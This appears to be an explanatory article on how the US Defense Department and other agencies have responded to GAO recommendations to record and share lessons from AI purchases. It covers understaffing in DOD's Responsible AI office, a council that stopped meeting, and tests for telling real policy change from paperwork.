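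GAO's public notes on these recommendations are out of date. They describe steps planned for March and September 2024 as still to come, so DOD may have done more than the notes show. But if DOD had published the instruction and told GAO, GAO would have had good reason to close the main recommendation.

Given this history, DOD's agreement in 2026 is weak evidence that it will act. DOD also agreed in 2023, and that time it gave a date.

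A new rule on recording lessons could also conflict with DOD's drive for speed. According to LexBlog, the department's January 2026 AI strategy is built partly around a "barrier removal" team that can waive requirements not set by statute. The team could therefore waive a DOD policy on recording lessons, and would probably be more likely to do so if the policy required a long report for every purchase rather than a one-page form.

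### Empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

In October 2026 GAO reported on DOD's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make the department's AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs the programme and also has the job of developing the toolkit. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

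The vacancies may last. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's report, says that the office was unlikely to fill them while it reorganized. In August 2025, DOD moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then, GAO notes, it had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official. GAO addressed its recommendation on lessons to the under secretary for acquisition, so the two under secretaries' organizations will need to cooperate for the toolkit to include new lessons.

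The toolkit is one task in DOD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the plan has 64 lines of effort and that the office's records showed 29 of them incomplete in April 2026.

DOD also has a council where officials from different parts of the department discuss Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because, officials said, they had other priorities. Officials from four parts of DOD told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during this time. For example, the Air Force had trouble finding out what other parts of the department did when it was setting up its own oversight.

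When the council's meetings stopped, the Air Force had no easy way to get the information, which shows the weakness of relying on meetings to share experience, even within one department.

One branch of the office now plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and best practices across DOD. This could become part of the process GAO asked for in April, but the plan, as officials described it, does not specifically cover purchases or sharing with other agencies. With so few staff, the office may also struggle to check and organize what it collects.

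GAO recommended that DOD give the council a charter and address the programme's staffing needs. DOD agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce.

DOD's slow response to a 2022 GAO recommendation shows why GAO might turn to Congress. GAO had asked DOD to define who does what when different parts of the department work together on AI. DOD issued a charter for its Chief Digital and AI Office in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive that was to define those roles. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in August 2026, more than four years after making it.

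As Bot Mutiny describes it, GAO's suggestion to Congress does not cover the 2023 recommendation on guidance for AI purchases or the 2026 one on lessons. Congress could include them in the same legislation. DOD's barrier removal team would not have the power to waive a duty set by statute.

GAO will probably return to the subject. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring how the government uses AI and hiring more AI experts, according to Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

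### Telling real change from paperwork

An agency could change its policy in an afternoon without changing what its officials do. Consider two invented rules:

- "Officials should document lessons learned from AI acquisitions and share them as appropriate."
- "Within 30 days of awarding, renewing or ending an AI contract, including one the agency cancels, the programme manager must write down what the next buyer should do differently. The acquisition office must upload the note within two weeks."

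The first rule uses the right words, but nobody could tell whether an official had broken it. Under the second, a manager can check the list of contracts against the list of notes to see which contracts have no notes.

Even the second rule could become a formality, so someone has to read the notes and send back the useless ones.

The lessons from the purchases GAO studied are already partly known, so they can be used to test whether the agencies' processes work. If DHS's process works, the repository should have entries on how FEMA's damage assessment tool confused types of dwelling and why FEMA stopped using its disaster planner. VA should have an entry on how it compared SoKat's engine with its existing tools. GSA could add the contract terms it reused for USAi and why it thought they had worked, and DOD could describe what NIPRGPT's users lost when the chatbot closed.

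The agencies could write these entries within weeks if the people involved still work there or left good files. If the entries are still missing a year after the policies change, officials are probably not following the new policies.

The public could not run this test because only executive branch agencies may use the repository. GSA could help by publishing how many entries each agency has submitted and how many concern purchases the agency abandoned, without revealing prices or trade secrets. Readers could then see, for example, whether DOD had submitted only a few entries despite having 1,319 AI contracts in 2026.

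GAO is better placed to check because it can ask to see the entries. Before closing a recommendation, it could read a sample and ask several buyers whether a lesson had changed a solicitation, a test or a price. GAO does not usually require this, and might accept a new policy as enough. But the purpose of submitting lessons, according to the recommendations, is "sharing and application by other agencies", so GAO has good reason to ask whether another agency has applied one.

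GAO's decision would be harder if the repository were not running. It could close the recommendation to an agency that had collected good lessons, because the agency had met the spirit of the request, but no other buyer would have benefited yet. It would be better to leave the recommendation open, publicly credit the agency for its work, and say that GSA was responsible for the delay.
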